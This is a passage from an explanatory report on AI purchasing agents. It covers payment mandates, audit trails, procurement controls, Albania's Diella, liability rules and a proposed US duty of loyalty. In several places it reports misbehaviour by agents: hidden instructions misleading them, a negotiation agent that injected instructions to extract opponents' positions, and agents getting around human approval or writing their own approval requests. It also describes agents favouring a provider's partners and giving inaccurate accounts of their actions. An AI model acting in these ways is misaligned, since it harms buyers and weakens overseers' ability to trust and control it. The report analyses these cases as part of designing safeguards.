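Mastercard's newer system, Verifiable Intent, does cover the shopper's instructions to the agent, linking them to the shopper's verified identity and the outcome of the transaction. It was developed with Google and published in March 2026. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, regards it as complementary to AP2, which standardises how people define consent, while Verifiable Intent standardises how they present it as evidence. The system is still at version 0.1, so it is too early to say how well it will work in real disputes.

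American Express launched a system called ACE in April 2026. According to Mastercard's guide, cardholders use the American Express app to link an agent to a card, see their linked agents and review outstanding purchases. American Express also records what the cardholder intends to buy and uses that record to validate transactions. Because American Express both issues the card and runs the network, it can match the cardholder, the intention and the payment. On the Mastercard network, a separate bank usually issues the card, so the evidence has to pass between companies.

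When a permission covers several purchases, someone must also keep a running total. If the clinic lets its agent pay up to $1,600 a month for a year, the agent could spend 12 × $1,600 = $19,200, unless the clinic also sets a lower overall budget. AP2 supports such a budget, but the company that checks it must track every earlier payment under the same mandate.

The card networks are considering a shared record of what buyers have authorised. EMVCo develops technical standards for card payments, and Subscription Insider's *AI Agents Raise a New Question* notes that six card networks own it, including Visa, Mastercard and American Express. In September, EMVCo (2026) published a voluntary draft framework for "Intent Services", which would let companies register what a consumer had authorised, look it up and update it after each purchase. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card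 Payments* gives the example of a shopper who allows an agent to spend $300 a month on groceries. The first three purchases may stay within the limit and the fourth exceed it, even though the card is still valid and the shop has done nothing wrong.

### What banks can see

Banks have been uneasy about agents that pay without such records. In September, a coalition of global banks warned that shopping agents could expose card details and weaken payment security (Revell, 2026, *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams*). The banks also feared that agents were developing faster than consumer protections and industry standards. A week later, *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that merchants, card issuers and networks do not routinely exchange information about what the consumer authorised.

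In November, a panel at the annual conference of The Clearing House, a US payments company, discussed how banks could verify what shoppers had delegated to software agents. A bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). The panel also heard that a shopping task could give an agent access to more of a bank account than the purchase requires.

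In the shirt example, the shopper's bank would see a payment of less than $30 to a clothing retailer and have no apparent reason to block it. AP2 could let the bank see the limits in a payment mandate, but the bank would see only a hash of the basket. To find out whether the shopper had authorised this particular shirt, the bank would have to get the checkout mandate from the retailer or the agent provider. AP2 does not yet define an automated way to request it.

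Retailers need the evidence too. The law firm Pinsent Masons warns that some customers may blame an agent to reverse a purchase they regret. It advises retailers to ask their payment providers what proof of authorisation they should keep, and whether they will also need evidence of the agent's identity and the customer's instructions.

### When the record is accurate but the purchase is wrong

A signed mandate can misstate what the buyer meant. *Inside agentic commerce* (Reiskind, McWaters and Vale, 2026) gives the example of a shopper who asks for blue pants and receives blue underwear because the agent used the British meaning of "pants". If the shopper had approved a mandate listing the underwear by its product number, every signature and hash would still be valid.

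The clinic could make a similar mistake. If the manager asks for "the usual gloves" and the agent drafts an open mandate for NX-20 Light instead of NX-20, the manager may not notice the extra word. AP2 does not specify how an agent should turn a request into a mandate. Keeping the original request, as Luitel recommends, would at least show where the mistake occurred.

Companies can also read the same price limit differently. The AP2 documentation calls for price limits in cents, but one example gives a maximum of 100.50. If one company reads that as $100.50 and another as about one dollar, the second will reject orders that the buyer meant to allow. Mistaking cents for dollars would be more expensive, because a limit of 10,050 cents ($100.50) would become $10,050.

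A signature records that someone approved the mandate, but not that they understood it. Hossain and colleagues found that people approve some forbidden actions even when the screen is well designed. A mandate could turn a careless tap into strong evidence against the buyer. The manager who approved NX-20 Light would find it harder to dispute the order than if the clinic had no record.

The signature's value as evidence also depends on whose key made it. AP2 allows two arrangements. In one, the trusted surface signs with a credential that an independent issuer, such as a bank, has given the buyer. In the other, the agent provider displays the mandate on its own trusted surface and signs with its own key. The second is simpler to set up, but if the clinic and the agent provider disagree about what the manager approved, the main evidence comes from the provider itself. The provider must keep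 its key away from the language model, which protects against a rogue agent but not against a dishonest or careless provider.

Even a clear mandate does not show that the agent chose well. Suppose the manager allows up to $1,600, and the agent pays $1,590 for gloves that another approved vendor was selling for $1,440. The order meets every condition, and the mandate does not record the cheaper offer. According to the AP2 documentation, hidden instructions could also lead an agent to buy a poor product. The conditions limit the buyer's loss, but the clinic could still lose nearly all of the $1,600 if the gloves are unusable.

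Asking the agent to record its reasons has limited value, because the language model that writes the explanation may cite price when it actually favoured the first vendor on the list. The agent's account of its actions can also be wrong, as with the log that miscounted the items in a pizza order.

Ordinary software should therefore save what the agent received, including the offers in their original order and the pages it opened, along with the model version. A reviewer could then repeat the shuffling test on the actual offers to see whether their order influenced the purchase. The saved offers would also include the $1,440 price, which might not appear in either the mandate or the agent's explanation.

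### Who keeps the records and who can read them

An audit trail can reveal a lot about the buyer. An order for gloves is fairly harmless, but a request for medicine, recorded in the buyer's own words, may explain why they need it. Card networks can add further details. According to Mastercard's guide, Visa's system can include identifiers of the shopper's device and location.

AP2 limits what each company sees. If the clinic approves three vendors, the agent shows each vendor only that vendor's entry on the list. The trusted surface can add dummy entries so that the vendor can't count its rivals. The wallet receives a hash of the basket instead of the basket itself. Somebody could sometimes identify an ordinary purchase by hashing thousands of likely baskets until one matched, so AP2 requires the vendor's file to contain enough randomness to make guessing impractical.

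The clinic's $1,600 spending limit is also a commercial secret. The limit is in the payment mandate, which AP2 sends to the payment companies and not to the vendor. But a vendor that acts as its own payment processor might learn the limit while checking the payment. By then it has already fixed the price of this order, but it would know how much to ask for the next one.

Different companies hold different records to protect the buyer's privacy, but they must be able to join those records in a dispute. Under AP2, they can join the records because both mandates contain the hash of the same basket.

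| Record | Who may be able to supply it |
|---|---|
| Checkout mandate and receipt | Agent provider, vendor |
| Payment mandate and receipt | Agent provider, wallet, card network, payment processor |

An investigator first recomputes the hash of the vendor's file, then checks the signatures and conditions and matches each receipt to its mandate. If every check passes, the mandates can serve as evidence of what the buyer and each company saw. One missing or damaged file can break the links between the records. A screenshot or retyped copy can't replace the original file, because software has to compute the hash from the original's exact encoding.

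AP2 does not specify how long companies must keep the records, how a buyer can retrieve them or who bears the loss. The agent provider is the only company that may hold all the records, which is a problem if the dispute is with that provider or it has gone out of business. The clinic should therefore save its own copy of each request, both mandates and both receipts when it places the order. It should keep them at least until it can no longer return the gloves, claim on a warranty or dispute the payment.

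## Controls inside a buying organisation

Good records help the clinic work out what went wrong with an order. Organisations also have older controls, designed for human purchasers, to prevent one person's mistake or dishonesty from resulting in an order. Some of these controls work even better on software, but others stop working without anyone noticing.

### Separating the people who request, choose, approve and pay

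Under separation of duties, different people handle different steps of a purchase. At the clinic, a nurse requests gloves, somebody compares vendors, the manager approves the order and the bookkeeper pays the invoice. If the manager tried to buy overpriced gloves from a cousin, the nurse or the bookkeeper might question it. Separation also catches honest mistakes, because each person knows different things. The nurse remembers which gloves tore last month, and the bookkeeper notices that the vendor's bank account has changed.

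A software agent has no relatives to favour, and software can enforce its permissions exactly. A manager might persuade a bookkeeper to pay early, but an agent without a payment token can't pay, whatever it has concluded. But an agent doesn't fear losing its job, and an organisation in a hurry may give it one login that covers every step of a purchase.

Patel (2026), in *Authorization Before Autonomy*, proposes strict boundaries between agents, so that one can't acquire another's authority just by taking part in the same task. In purchasing, this would prevent the agent that compares vendors from approving a new one, changing a vendor's bank details or releasing a payment. The proposal is sensible, but the article is an opinion piece and has no data on whether such boundaries reduce losses.

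### When copies of one model fill every role

A company could separate purchasing duties by having one agent choose vendors, another approve orders and a third pay. But if all three run on the same model and read the same product page, a single forged certificate or set of hidden instructions may mislead them all.

Suppose the choosing agent accepts 10% of bad vendors, and the approving agent then accepts a share r of those. The share of bad vendors that get past both is

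0.10 × r.

If the choosing agent and the approving agent each miss 10% of bad vendors, and their mistakes are independent, the approving agent will also miss 10% of the bad vendors that the choosing agent missed. In that case r is 10%, and only 1% of bad vendors get through. If the agents tend to make the same mistakes and r is 80%, then 8% get through, only two percentage points fewer than with one check.

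There is little direct evidence of how large r is in purchasing. In *DRNOISE*, four models from different companies mostly gave up correct answers for the same false one, so changing the model may not help much either. A company can measure r by testing its choosing agent, collecting the bad vendors it accepts, and showing them to the approving agent.

Separation can also fail because the approver sees only what the chooser passes on. Patel points out that an agent may write its own approval request, or split a risky action into steps that each look reasonable. The article also cites Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. Over 12 months of tests on agents in use, the team repeatedly found ways around human approval.

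Giving the approving agent different evidence from the choosing agent probably matters more than running it on a different model. The approving agent should fetch the certificate's entry from the issuer's register itself, without using the choosing agent's link or summary. Ordinary software can match the order, delivery and invoice before payment, and a person can decide whether to approve a new vendor.

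### Approved vendors, a named owner and a way to stop

Once somebody has investigated a vendor and added it to an approved list, colleagues can order from that vendor without repeating the work. PwC's *How AI agents are transforming procurement* describes agents that check the list, existing contracts and stock before passing on a request, while people make the high-risk and high-value decisions. PwC forecasts that agents will partly automate about 80% of this work, but it sells advice on such projects.

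An agent needs each entry in the clinic's list of approved vendors to include the product, the certificate, the vendor's bank account and the date when approval expires. Company names alone may be enough for an experienced buyer, who knows that the clinic approved a vendor for paper towels and not for gloves. An agent with only the names could order NX-20 Light from a vendor that the clinic had approved only for NX-20. The agent can suggest additions to the list, but if it can also make them, the list no longer limits its purchases.

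Every agent also needs a named owner, a person who knows what it may buy, receives its alerts and can switch it off. A department is a poor owner because everyone in it can assume that somebody else is watching. A World Economic Forum article by Rohan Sharma, summarised in PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't*, suggests that boards make managers defend one of an agent's major decisions as if under legal scrutiny. For a simpler check, the clinic could ask the owner to explain last month's most unusual order.

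Suspension has to be quick because agents can keep buying when staff are away. Suppose an agent starts placing six unnecessary orders an hour, averaging $200 each, at five o'clock on Friday. By nine on Monday it will have placed 384 orders worth $76,800, unless a spending limit stops it. Software should also suspend the agent when something is plainly wrong, such as a third identical order in a day.

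Switching off the agent doesn't cancel what it has already bought. The owner also has to revoke its payment tokens and any open mandates, then ask vendors to cancel orders they haven't shipped. Patel includes "rollback", or undoing an agent's actions, among the necessary controls. A company can restore its database by itself, but reversing a purchase depends on the vendor and the contract. The clinic should rehearse a suspension with a test order and see whether the order still goes through.

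### What a random sample can find

Organisations rarely review every purchase, so many check a sample afterwards. The arithmetic is the same as for the laboratory's sample of gloves. If a share p of purchases is wrong, the number of random checks that gives a 95% chance of including at least one wrong purchase is

ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong purchase, a reviewer needs to check 149 randomly chosen purchases if 2% are wrong, or 1,497 if 0.2% are wrong. Dividing three by the error rate gives about the same numbers, 150 and 1,500.

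Those numbers apply only if the reviewer recognises every mistake. If the reviewer recognises only 70% of them, the clinic needs 213 checks in the first case and 2,139 in the second.

A small organisation may not make that many purchases. If the clinic places 600 orders a year and one is disastrous, a random sample of 149 has only about a 25% chance of including it. To raise the chance to 95%, the clinic would have to review 570 orders, which is almost as much work as reviewing them all.

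Reviewing high-risk orders before the agent commits to them can prevent more losses than checking a random sample of all orders. Suppose a hospital group makes 10,000 purchases a year, and 20 of them involve a false certificate, each costing the group $10,000. A random sample of 149 purchases would have about a 26% chance of including any of the 20. If all 20 are among the 300 orders for safety-critical items, reviewing those 300 before the agent commits would take about twice as much work as the sample. A reviewer who catches 70% of the false certificates would stop 14 of the 20 purchases and save $140,000.

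These figures are invented, but they show why rare, serious mistakes call for full review of the purchases where they could occur. The hospital knows which products could injure a patient and which orders are large enough to hurt its budget, so it can choose what to review in full by type and value, even without knowing which certificate is false. The review has to happen before the purchase, since finding a false certificate in next month's sample doesn't help a patient who has already been exposed to the product.

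A random sample is still good for measuring common mistakes. If 149 random purchases contain no errors, the hospital can be 95% confident that the overall error rate is below about 2%. The hospital can also compare samples from before and after a model update.

Sampling also tests whether purchases are in the right category. *From Automation to Autonomy* (Romano, 2026), published in August by the market-research firm IBISWorld, identifies irregular and one-off purchases, whose records often list suppliers twice and lack category codes, as an area where AI misclassifies spending. If an agent labelled a new vendor's product as a routine reorder, the purchase would avoid the full review, and only a sample of "routine" orders would reveal the error. The software should draw the sample from bank payments, because the agent's own log may leave out a purchase.

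### Rules for the clinic's purchases

The clinic could combine these controls as follows.

| Type of purchase | What the agent may do | Who decides | What people review later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine reorder (same product, vendor and certificate) | Order and pay within its limits | The manager, once, by setting the rule | A random sample every month |
| New vendor | Search, collect evidence and propose | The manager, after the bookkeeper confirms the bank details | The first three orders, in full |
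| Long contract | Compare terms and negotiate, but not sign | The clinic's owner | Price and service every three months, and the contract again before it renews |
| Safety-critical item (first order, or any change) | Collect evidence and prepare the order | A nurse judges the product and the manager approves the order | Product and batch numbers on every delivery, and every reported fault |

If a purchase fits two rows, the stricter one should apply. The first order for the gloves falls in the last row. Once a nurse has accepted NX-20 and the manager has approved it, later orders for the same gloves move to the first row. If the vendor offers NX-20 Light instead, the order goes back to the last row. Even for routine reorders, software checks every certificate against the register, though a person reads only a few.

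A very small clinic may not have enough people to fill the roles in the table. If the owner is also the manager and the bookkeeper, an outside accountant could review the payments every month. Nobody has tested this division of work, so the clinic would need to try it with deliberately faulty orders, as it did with its approval screen.

### Agents that negotiate with suppliers

Some large companies have already gone further than the clinic's table allows. PYMNTS reports that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use AI to negotiate more supplier deals than their staff could handle, and that the resulting terms are binding. It doesn't report how far the agents may move on price, which suppliers they deal with, when a person takes over or who signs, so it is unclear how much control the companies have kept. These cases are evidence that agents can negotiate real contracts, but not that any particular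 limit works.

Consultants and analysts describe a more cautious division of work. In PwC's model of sourcing, an agent drafts the request for proposals and suggests tactics, but a manager negotiates with the supplier and chooses the winner together with the department that needs the goods. Romano also leaves supplier awards, commercial trade-offs and high-value exceptions to people. One of Romano's examples is a car-parts company that used software from Keelvar to find suppliers and compare bids, while its managers concentrated on quality and final negotiations. Sourcing took 6 to 8 weeks instead of 12 to 14, and supplier quality scores rose by 15%. This example covers one customer of a commercial product, has no comparison group, and provides more evidence about speed than about control.

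A negotiating agent also needs protection from the other side's agent. PYMNTS describes research led by Jared Curhan and Michelle Vaccaro of MIT, in which agents entered by people from more than 40 countries held over 180,000 negotiations. Warm agents generally did better than ruthless ones, but one successful entry, "Inject+Voss", used hidden instructions to trick its opponents into revealing their private positions. A company could keep its highest acceptable price in separate software that only accepts or rejects a proposed deal. The agent could still work out that price by proposing many deals, so the software should restrict how often the agent can propose one.

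Limits on each deal can't prevent harm that builds up across many deals. In a hypothetical example from Sharma's article, an agent renegotiates many supplier contracts for small savings until a critical supplier collapses. Every discount might have been within the agent's limits. The agent's owner therefore needs to check the total effect on each important supplier, which no one sees when approving contracts one at a time. Human purchasing departments can make the same mistake, but an agent could make it much faster.

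### What Albania's Diella decides

Public procurement is a harder case because the losing vendors have rights. A private company can usually choose a supplier without explaining why, whereas a public body has to treat bidders equally and give reasons for its choice. It also spends public money, often in places where officials have taken bribes.

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would become a minister and oversee public tenders, which Rama said would be "100% incorruptible". Until then, Diella had been an assistant on a government website. According to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025), the decree approving the cabinet didn't list Diella, and the constitution requires ministers to be natural persons. The decree made Rama responsible for the virtual minister's "establishment and functioning".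 A month after the announcement, DW found no evidence that Diella had a real decision-making role.

There is still no sign that Diella has awarded a contract, because the government hasn't built the system that would evaluate bids. Albania changed its procurement law in 2024 to allow AI. European Movement Albania's *Working Group for Chapter 5* (2026) lists the planned uses, which include estimating contract values, drafting specifications, evaluating bids and managing complaints. Rama has said the government is ready to start building the system, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*. The agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike* reports that the economy minister hopes to bring AI into public procurement by autumn 2027.

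The new system may not be Diella. Brojka (2026), in *AI in Public Procurement in Albania*, understood that the state would buy a separate procurement system, but Rama still calls the new system Diella.

The Albanian Government has described Diella's future powers in two ways. At a 2026 press conference, which the government has published in English, Rama said Diella would review and evaluate offers itself, and anyone with an objection could have the whole process reviewed manually. When the government presented its new model of centralised purchasing, it said technology would support every step but people would still make the decisions. Both descriptions can be true only if an official has the evidence, time and authority to reject Diella's evaluation. If an official always approves the bid Diella ranks first, Diella has in effect made the decision.

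For now, people evaluate the bids, and the public body running the tender awards the contract. Rama says ministries no longer run tenders, which have moved to a specialised Central Purchasing Operator, although some agencies and local authorities still hold their own. At the press conference, Rama didn't say who would sign an award based on Diella's evaluation. Brojka found that the amended law doesn't settle who would monitor the system or which institution would be liable if it went wrong.

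### How a losing bidder can appeal

A losing bidder in Albania can complain to the body that ran the tender and to the Public Procurement Commission. Myzyri (2024), then the commission's chair, described it as the highest administrative body for such complaints, with five members, including the chair. Suppliers can file complaints online, and the commission publishes its decisions, according to the Open Contracting Partnership.

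The commission can stop a tender. Alfapress' *AKSH in trouble again* reports that in December 2025 it suspended a €4.8 million tender for internet services by AKSHI, the government agency whose staff work on Diella. Several companies had objected to the tender documents, and the commission accepted some of their requests. One of the bidders later challenged the evaluation committee's assessment of the offers. But *Comparative review of breaches of public procurement principles* (2026) concludes that applying principles such as equal treatment and reasoned decisions remains a clear challenge for the commission itself.

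Appealing against an AI evaluation could be harder still. Rama expects the new system to take bidders' information from more than 40 public registers. If one register omits a bridge that a builder completed, the system might give that builder no points for experience. The builder can easily correct the error if it can see the entry behind the score, but it has nothing specific to challenge if it learns only that its bid scored 71 points and the winner's scored 74. The manual review that Rama promises would also have to start from the bids, because reviewers who start from the system's scores may simply agree with them.

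The plans also weaken separation of duties. Brojka explains that the amended law allows AI to help freeze a tender after a complaint and unfreeze it after the response. The same system could evaluate the bids and, when a bidder disputes that evaluation, help decide whether the tender resumes.

A system that can't take a bribe still depends on people who choose its data, write its criteria and install its updates. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (September 2026) reported that the agency that developed Diella was under investigation for alleged bid-rigging. The allegations don't show that anyone manipulated Diella, but they do show why the people who maintain an evaluation system shouldn't also run tenders that it evaluates. Brojka adds that a system trained on corrupt past awards could keep favouring the same companies and make the results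 look legitimate.

Most governments use AI in procurement more modestly. In OECD figures that Brojka cites, 54% of the uses supported planning and preparation before a tender and 31% supported the tender itself. Brazil's Alice system scans for signs of fraud. This is safer than evaluating bids, because a false alarm takes up some of an auditor's time, whereas a wrong evaluation can lose a company the contract.

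### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a framework for organisations that use AI agents in January 2026. The government's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), calls it the first comprehensive guide of its kind. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) lists the framework's four parts as assessing and limiting risks in advance, making humans meaningfully accountable, adding technical controls, and enabling users to act responsibly. An update in May added case studies and advice on systems of several agents, agents from other companies and automation bias, according to a later Baker McKenzie note (2026).

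Albania's plans look weakest on limiting risks in advance. The amended law allows AI at almost every stage of a tender without specifying what kind of system the state may use or what it must not decide. The decree makes the prime minister accountable for the system, but a prime minister can't realistically answer for the scoring of each bid. The promised technical controls, full traceability and manual review, are good, but nobody can test them until the system exists. As for users, European Movement Albania reports that 904 procurement officials have certificates, but Brojka couldn't establish whether their training covers the use of AI in public decisions.

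The clinic's table would fit the four parts of Singapore's framework fairly well, but that doesn't show that it would prevent bad purchases. A framework lists controls for an organisation to consider, and the organisation still has to find out whether its own controls catch mistakes. Following Singapore's framework is voluntary. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, whether or not they follow it.

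## Who answers for a wrong purchase

An organisation can decide which employee answers for an agent's orders, but that doesn't determine whether it can recover its money from anyone outside. If a clinic uses an agent to order gloves and ends up with ones it can't use, the loss could fall on the clinic, the agent's provider, the vendor or a bank, depending on what went wrong.

### Four causes of a wrong purchase

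The manager may have given a bad instruction, such as asking for 2,000 boxes of gloves instead of 200. The manager could have prevented this mistake most easily, although an agent that compared the order with earlier ones might have questioned it. The clinic bears the loss unless the vendor takes the gloves back.

An agent sometimes misreads a clear instruction. For example, a clinic manager asks for 200 boxes, and the agent orders 200 cartons of ten boxes each. The agent provider was best placed to prevent this because it designs and tests the software. But the vendor has supplied what the agent ordered and will expect the clinic to pay.

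A vendor may also deceive the agent, for instance by presenting another company's certificate. The clinic then has a claim against the vendor, which is worth little if the vendor has disappeared. The agent provider could have reduced the risk by making the agent check the certificate against the issuer's register.

Finally, the agent may favour its provider's commercial partners. Suppose it buys suitable gloves for $7.60 a box from a vendor that pays the provider a commission, and passes over the same gloves at $7.20. The clinic pays $80 too much for 200 boxes and probably never finds out.

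| What went wrong | Who could most easily have prevented it | Who usually bears the loss now |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer gave a bad instruction | Buyer | Buyer |
| The agent misread a clear instruction | Agent provider | Buyer, unless the vendor or provider agrees to help |
| The vendor deceived the agent | Vendor | Vendor, if the buyer can enforce a claim or win a card dispute; otherwise the buyer |
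| The agent favoured a partner | Agent provider | Buyer, often without knowing |

The cause of a wrong purchase can be hard to identify. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive room than expected. The user may have given a poor instruction, or the agent may have misread a reasonable one. If the hotel pays the agent's provider a commission, that may also have influenced the choice.

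Providers' terms leave most of the risk with the buyer. In *Loyal Agent Evals*, Greenwood (2026) reviewed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April. All four used accuracy warnings, warranty disclaimers and limits on liability to make users responsible for relying on the product. None accepted a duty of loyalty, and paying for a better version generally didn't change the legal position.

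### Why software is not a legal agent

In law, an agent is a person or company that acts for somebody else (the principal). A human purchasing agent who ignores the principal's instructions may have to pay for the resulting loss, but software can't owe anyone money. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a policy brief from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), explains that the law treats software as an instrument of the person using it.

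The company behind the software doesn't automatically become the buyer's legal agent. Genasci Smith and colleagues think courts are unlikely to impose an agent's duties on the company, because agency law requires the principal to control what the agent does. A shopper can tell the software what to buy but can't control how the company trains it or which vendors it favours.

Electronic-contract law deals more with whether the buyer is bound. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law that calls such programs "electronic agents". Under the UETA, two programs can form a contract even if no person reviews what they do, and the law can attribute a program's acts to the person who uses it. So the clinic can't escape the order for 200 cartons merely by showing that nobody there saw it. It would have a better argument if the vendor knew or should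 have known that the order was a mistake.

Section 10(b) of the UETA lets people undo some mistakes in automated transactions if the system gave them no chance to prevent or correct the error. They have to report the mistake promptly and must not have benefited from the goods. Greenwood suggests that a user may therefore be able to cancel a purchase that an agent made without giving them a chance to confirm it, and that a provider generally can't remove this right by contract.

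That reading may be too generous to buyers. The section covers an error that an individual makes when dealing with someone else's electronic agent, such as typing 100 instead of 10 on a vendor's website. If the buyer's own agent orders cartons instead of boxes, the individual made no error and the vendor's system may have worked correctly. Greenwood acknowledges that whether the UETA applies depends on the state and the facts.

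### Credit and debit card disputes

A card dispute can be quicker than a claim against the vendor, but US law gives shoppers more grounds to dispute a credit card payment than a debit card payment.

| Complaint | Credit card | Debit card |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody paid without authority | Shopper usually loses at most $50 | Shopper usually loses at most $500, and less after a prompt report |
| The goods never arrived | Shopper can dispute the charge as a billing error | No equivalent federal right; the card network's rules may help |
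| The vendor delivered something other than what it agreed to supply | Shopper can dispute the charge as a billing error | No equivalent federal right; the card network's rules may help |
| The vendor correctly delivered what the agent wrongly ordered | Depends on whether the agent had authority | Depends on whether the agent had authority |

Shoppers deceived by a vendor are usually better off if they paid by credit card. They generally have to send the card issuer a written dispute within 60 days of the statement showing the charge. If the dispute succeeds, the card network's rules often let the issuer recover the money from the vendor through the vendor's bank, so the issuer may lose nothing.

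When the agent exceeds its instructions, the shopper has to argue that the payment was unauthorised. Under the credit card rules, a payment is unauthorised only if whoever made it had no actual, implied or apparent authority. Apparent authority exists when the cardholder's own conduct gives others reason to believe that somebody may act for the cardholder. A shopper who connected a card to an agent and let it use checkouts may have given vendors that impression, even if they told the agent not to buy a particular shirt.

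The debit card rules look more generous to the shopper because they treat a payment as authorized only if whoever made it had actual authority. However, they generally don't protect against payments by a person to whom the shopper gave the card or its code, until the shopper tells the bank that this person may no longer use it. An agent isn't a person, and it is unclear whether its provider would count as the person who made the payment.

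None of these grounds helps a shopper whose agent favoured a partner, since the shopper authorised the purchase and the vendor delivered the right goods. The clinic has even less protection, because the rules on billing errors and debit payments cover consumers but not businesses.

### Should the provider pay?

One possible rule is that AI providers bear the loss when their software exceeds a customer's instructions. The company that can correct the software would then pay for its mistakes.

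Suppose an agent places a million orders a year and misreads one in 500, costing the buyer $40 each time. Buyers lose a total of $80,000 a year. An improvement that costs $30,000 and prevents half of these mistakes would save buyers $40,000, so it is worth making. But a provider that pays for none of the losses has little financial reason to make it. If the provider had to compensate buyers, it would gain from the improvement and could cover the remaining losses by charging four cents an order.

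One objection is that buyers might blame the agent for purchases they regret. If one buyer in 100 falsely claimed that a $40 order exceeded their instructions, and the provider paid, the provider would lose $400,000, ten times the genuine losses that remained. Signed mandates would help expose false claims about a price limit or product number, but not false claims about what the buyer meant by "a good hotel".

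It may be unclear which provider should pay. One company may have trained the model and another built the shopping service, while a vendor's hidden instructions caused the mistake. Somebody who runs an open-source agent at home may have no provider to claim against. A company that has to pay for every overreach could protect itself by making its agent ask the user about every purchase, but this would make the agent much less useful.

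These objections are better reasons to limit the rule than to reject it. A provider could be liable when a reliable record shows that its agent broke a definite instruction, such as a ban on buying. If a vendor tricked the agent, the provider could compensate the buyer and then pursue the vendor, which it could probably do more easily than the buyer could.

Greenwood proposes that providers voluntarily accept limited duties in their contracts with customers. Companies that sell software to law firms often do this already, because the firms must protect confidential communications with clients. A shopping service could similarly charge more for an agent that comes with a promise of loyalty. That would help buyers who choose it and can afford it, but judging by the terms Greenwood reviewed, the largest AI companies have felt little pressure to offer it to consumers.

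### The case for a duty of loyalty

Compensation for broken instructions doesn't help a buyer whose agent follows instructions but chooses the vendor that pays the agent's provider. Genasci Smith and colleagues therefore want the law to impose a duty of loyalty on the companies that develop and deploy an agent. These companies would have to act in the buyer's interest, without undisclosed conflicts of interest.

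Genasci Smith and colleagues give the example of Alexa for Shopping, an Amazon agent that can recommend and buy products. Amazon has reasons to keep shoppers in its own app and to favour companies that advertise with it. The researchers don't show that Alexa does either, but they point out that shoppers can't see how it compares Amazon's products with alternatives.

Disclosing a conflict is not enough, they argue, because a shopper needs time and skill to judge what the disclosure means, and another agent to switch to. Even a shopper who knows about a commission can't tell whether it changed the result without seeing the offers that the agent rejected. They propose four obligations:

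- disclose referral fees and other commercial relationships that could influence the agent
- do not steer users towards the company's own products or partners in ways that materially harm their interests
- use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to something else
- get the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions, for example in financial services

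The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, can already act against unfair or deceptive practices. Under its guidelines, people who endorse products should disclose connections to the seller, such as commissions. But Genasci Smith and colleagues note that the FTC's cases against AI companies have mostly concerned exaggerated marketing, and that it is unclear how the FTC would apply these guidelines to software agents.

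Lawsuits by individual buyers would be a weak substitute. If an agent steered 100,000 shoppers to offers that cost $3 more, they would lose $300,000 in total, but few would notice and nobody would have much reason to sue. Genasci Smith and colleagues also want companies to report serious incidents to the FTC, including unauthorised actions and major departures from instructions.

Although the proposal uses shopping examples, it might not cover ordinary shopping at first, because it would start with sectors such as healthcare and finance, where professionals already owe similar duties. It would also do little about honest mistakes, since even a loyal agent can confuse boxes with cartons.

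### The AI AGENT Act

A bill in the US Senate would apply a duty of loyalty to ordinary shopping as well. Senator Mark Warner's office (2026) released a discussion draft for comment on 29 June, and Warner introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July. The Congressional Record (2026) lists no co-sponsors and shows that the bill went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Davis Wright Tremaine described it as pending there, and there is no sign of progress since. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

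The details below come from Senator Mark Warner's office's June text, the *Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act of 2026* (2026). Genasci Smith and colleagues still called the bill a discussion draft in August, although it had already been introduced. Davis Wright Tremaine's analysis of the introduced bill describes the same main provisions as the draft, but Warner may have changed the wording of individual clauses.

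**The right to appoint an agent.** This right would let users of an online platform with more than 50 million US customers appoint an outside agent to manage their purchases there, on the same terms as if they shopped themselves. Amazon, which blocks outside agents, would have to admit them. A platform could charge reasonable fees for heavy use and refuse an insecure agent, but the agent's provider could appeal the refusal to the FTC. Users could withdraw an agent's authority at any time.

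The right wouldn't extend to the website of a small glove vendor. It is also unclear whether the clinic could use it on a large platform. The draft's heading refers to an individual's right, but *A Framework for America's AI Future*, from Senator Mark Warner's office, describes both individuals and businesses as customers who need a choice of agents.

An agent would owe its user loyalty and care. It could not benefit itself at the user's expense, cause reasonably foreseeable harm, or go against the user's directions or reasonable expectations, and it would have to act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person. Users could not waive these protections, and a provider could not use its terms of service to lower what users may reasonably expect.

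The rule on directions seems to cover honest mistakes as well as disloyalty, so an agent that ordered cartons instead of boxes would break it. A hidden commission might not break any rule if the buyer paid no more and got equally good gloves. The draft has no separate duty to disclose commissions. The *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office, suggests that agents could earn commissions on sales through affiliate links if they didn't put their own interests above the user's. The Stanford proposal would require them to disclose such payments.

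The agent would have to record its actions as it takes them and give users the records on request, except any that the user had told it to delete. The records would help a shopper show that an agent bought something against instructions. They might not reveal favouritism, because they need not include the cheaper offers that the agent passed over.

Providers would have to register with the FTC before their agents could use the platforms' new access systems. The FTC could let them register by declaring that they comply, and it or an approved certifier would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration. Under the draft, people who run an agent for themselves also count as providers, so somebody who installs an open-source shopping agent at home would apparently have to register too.

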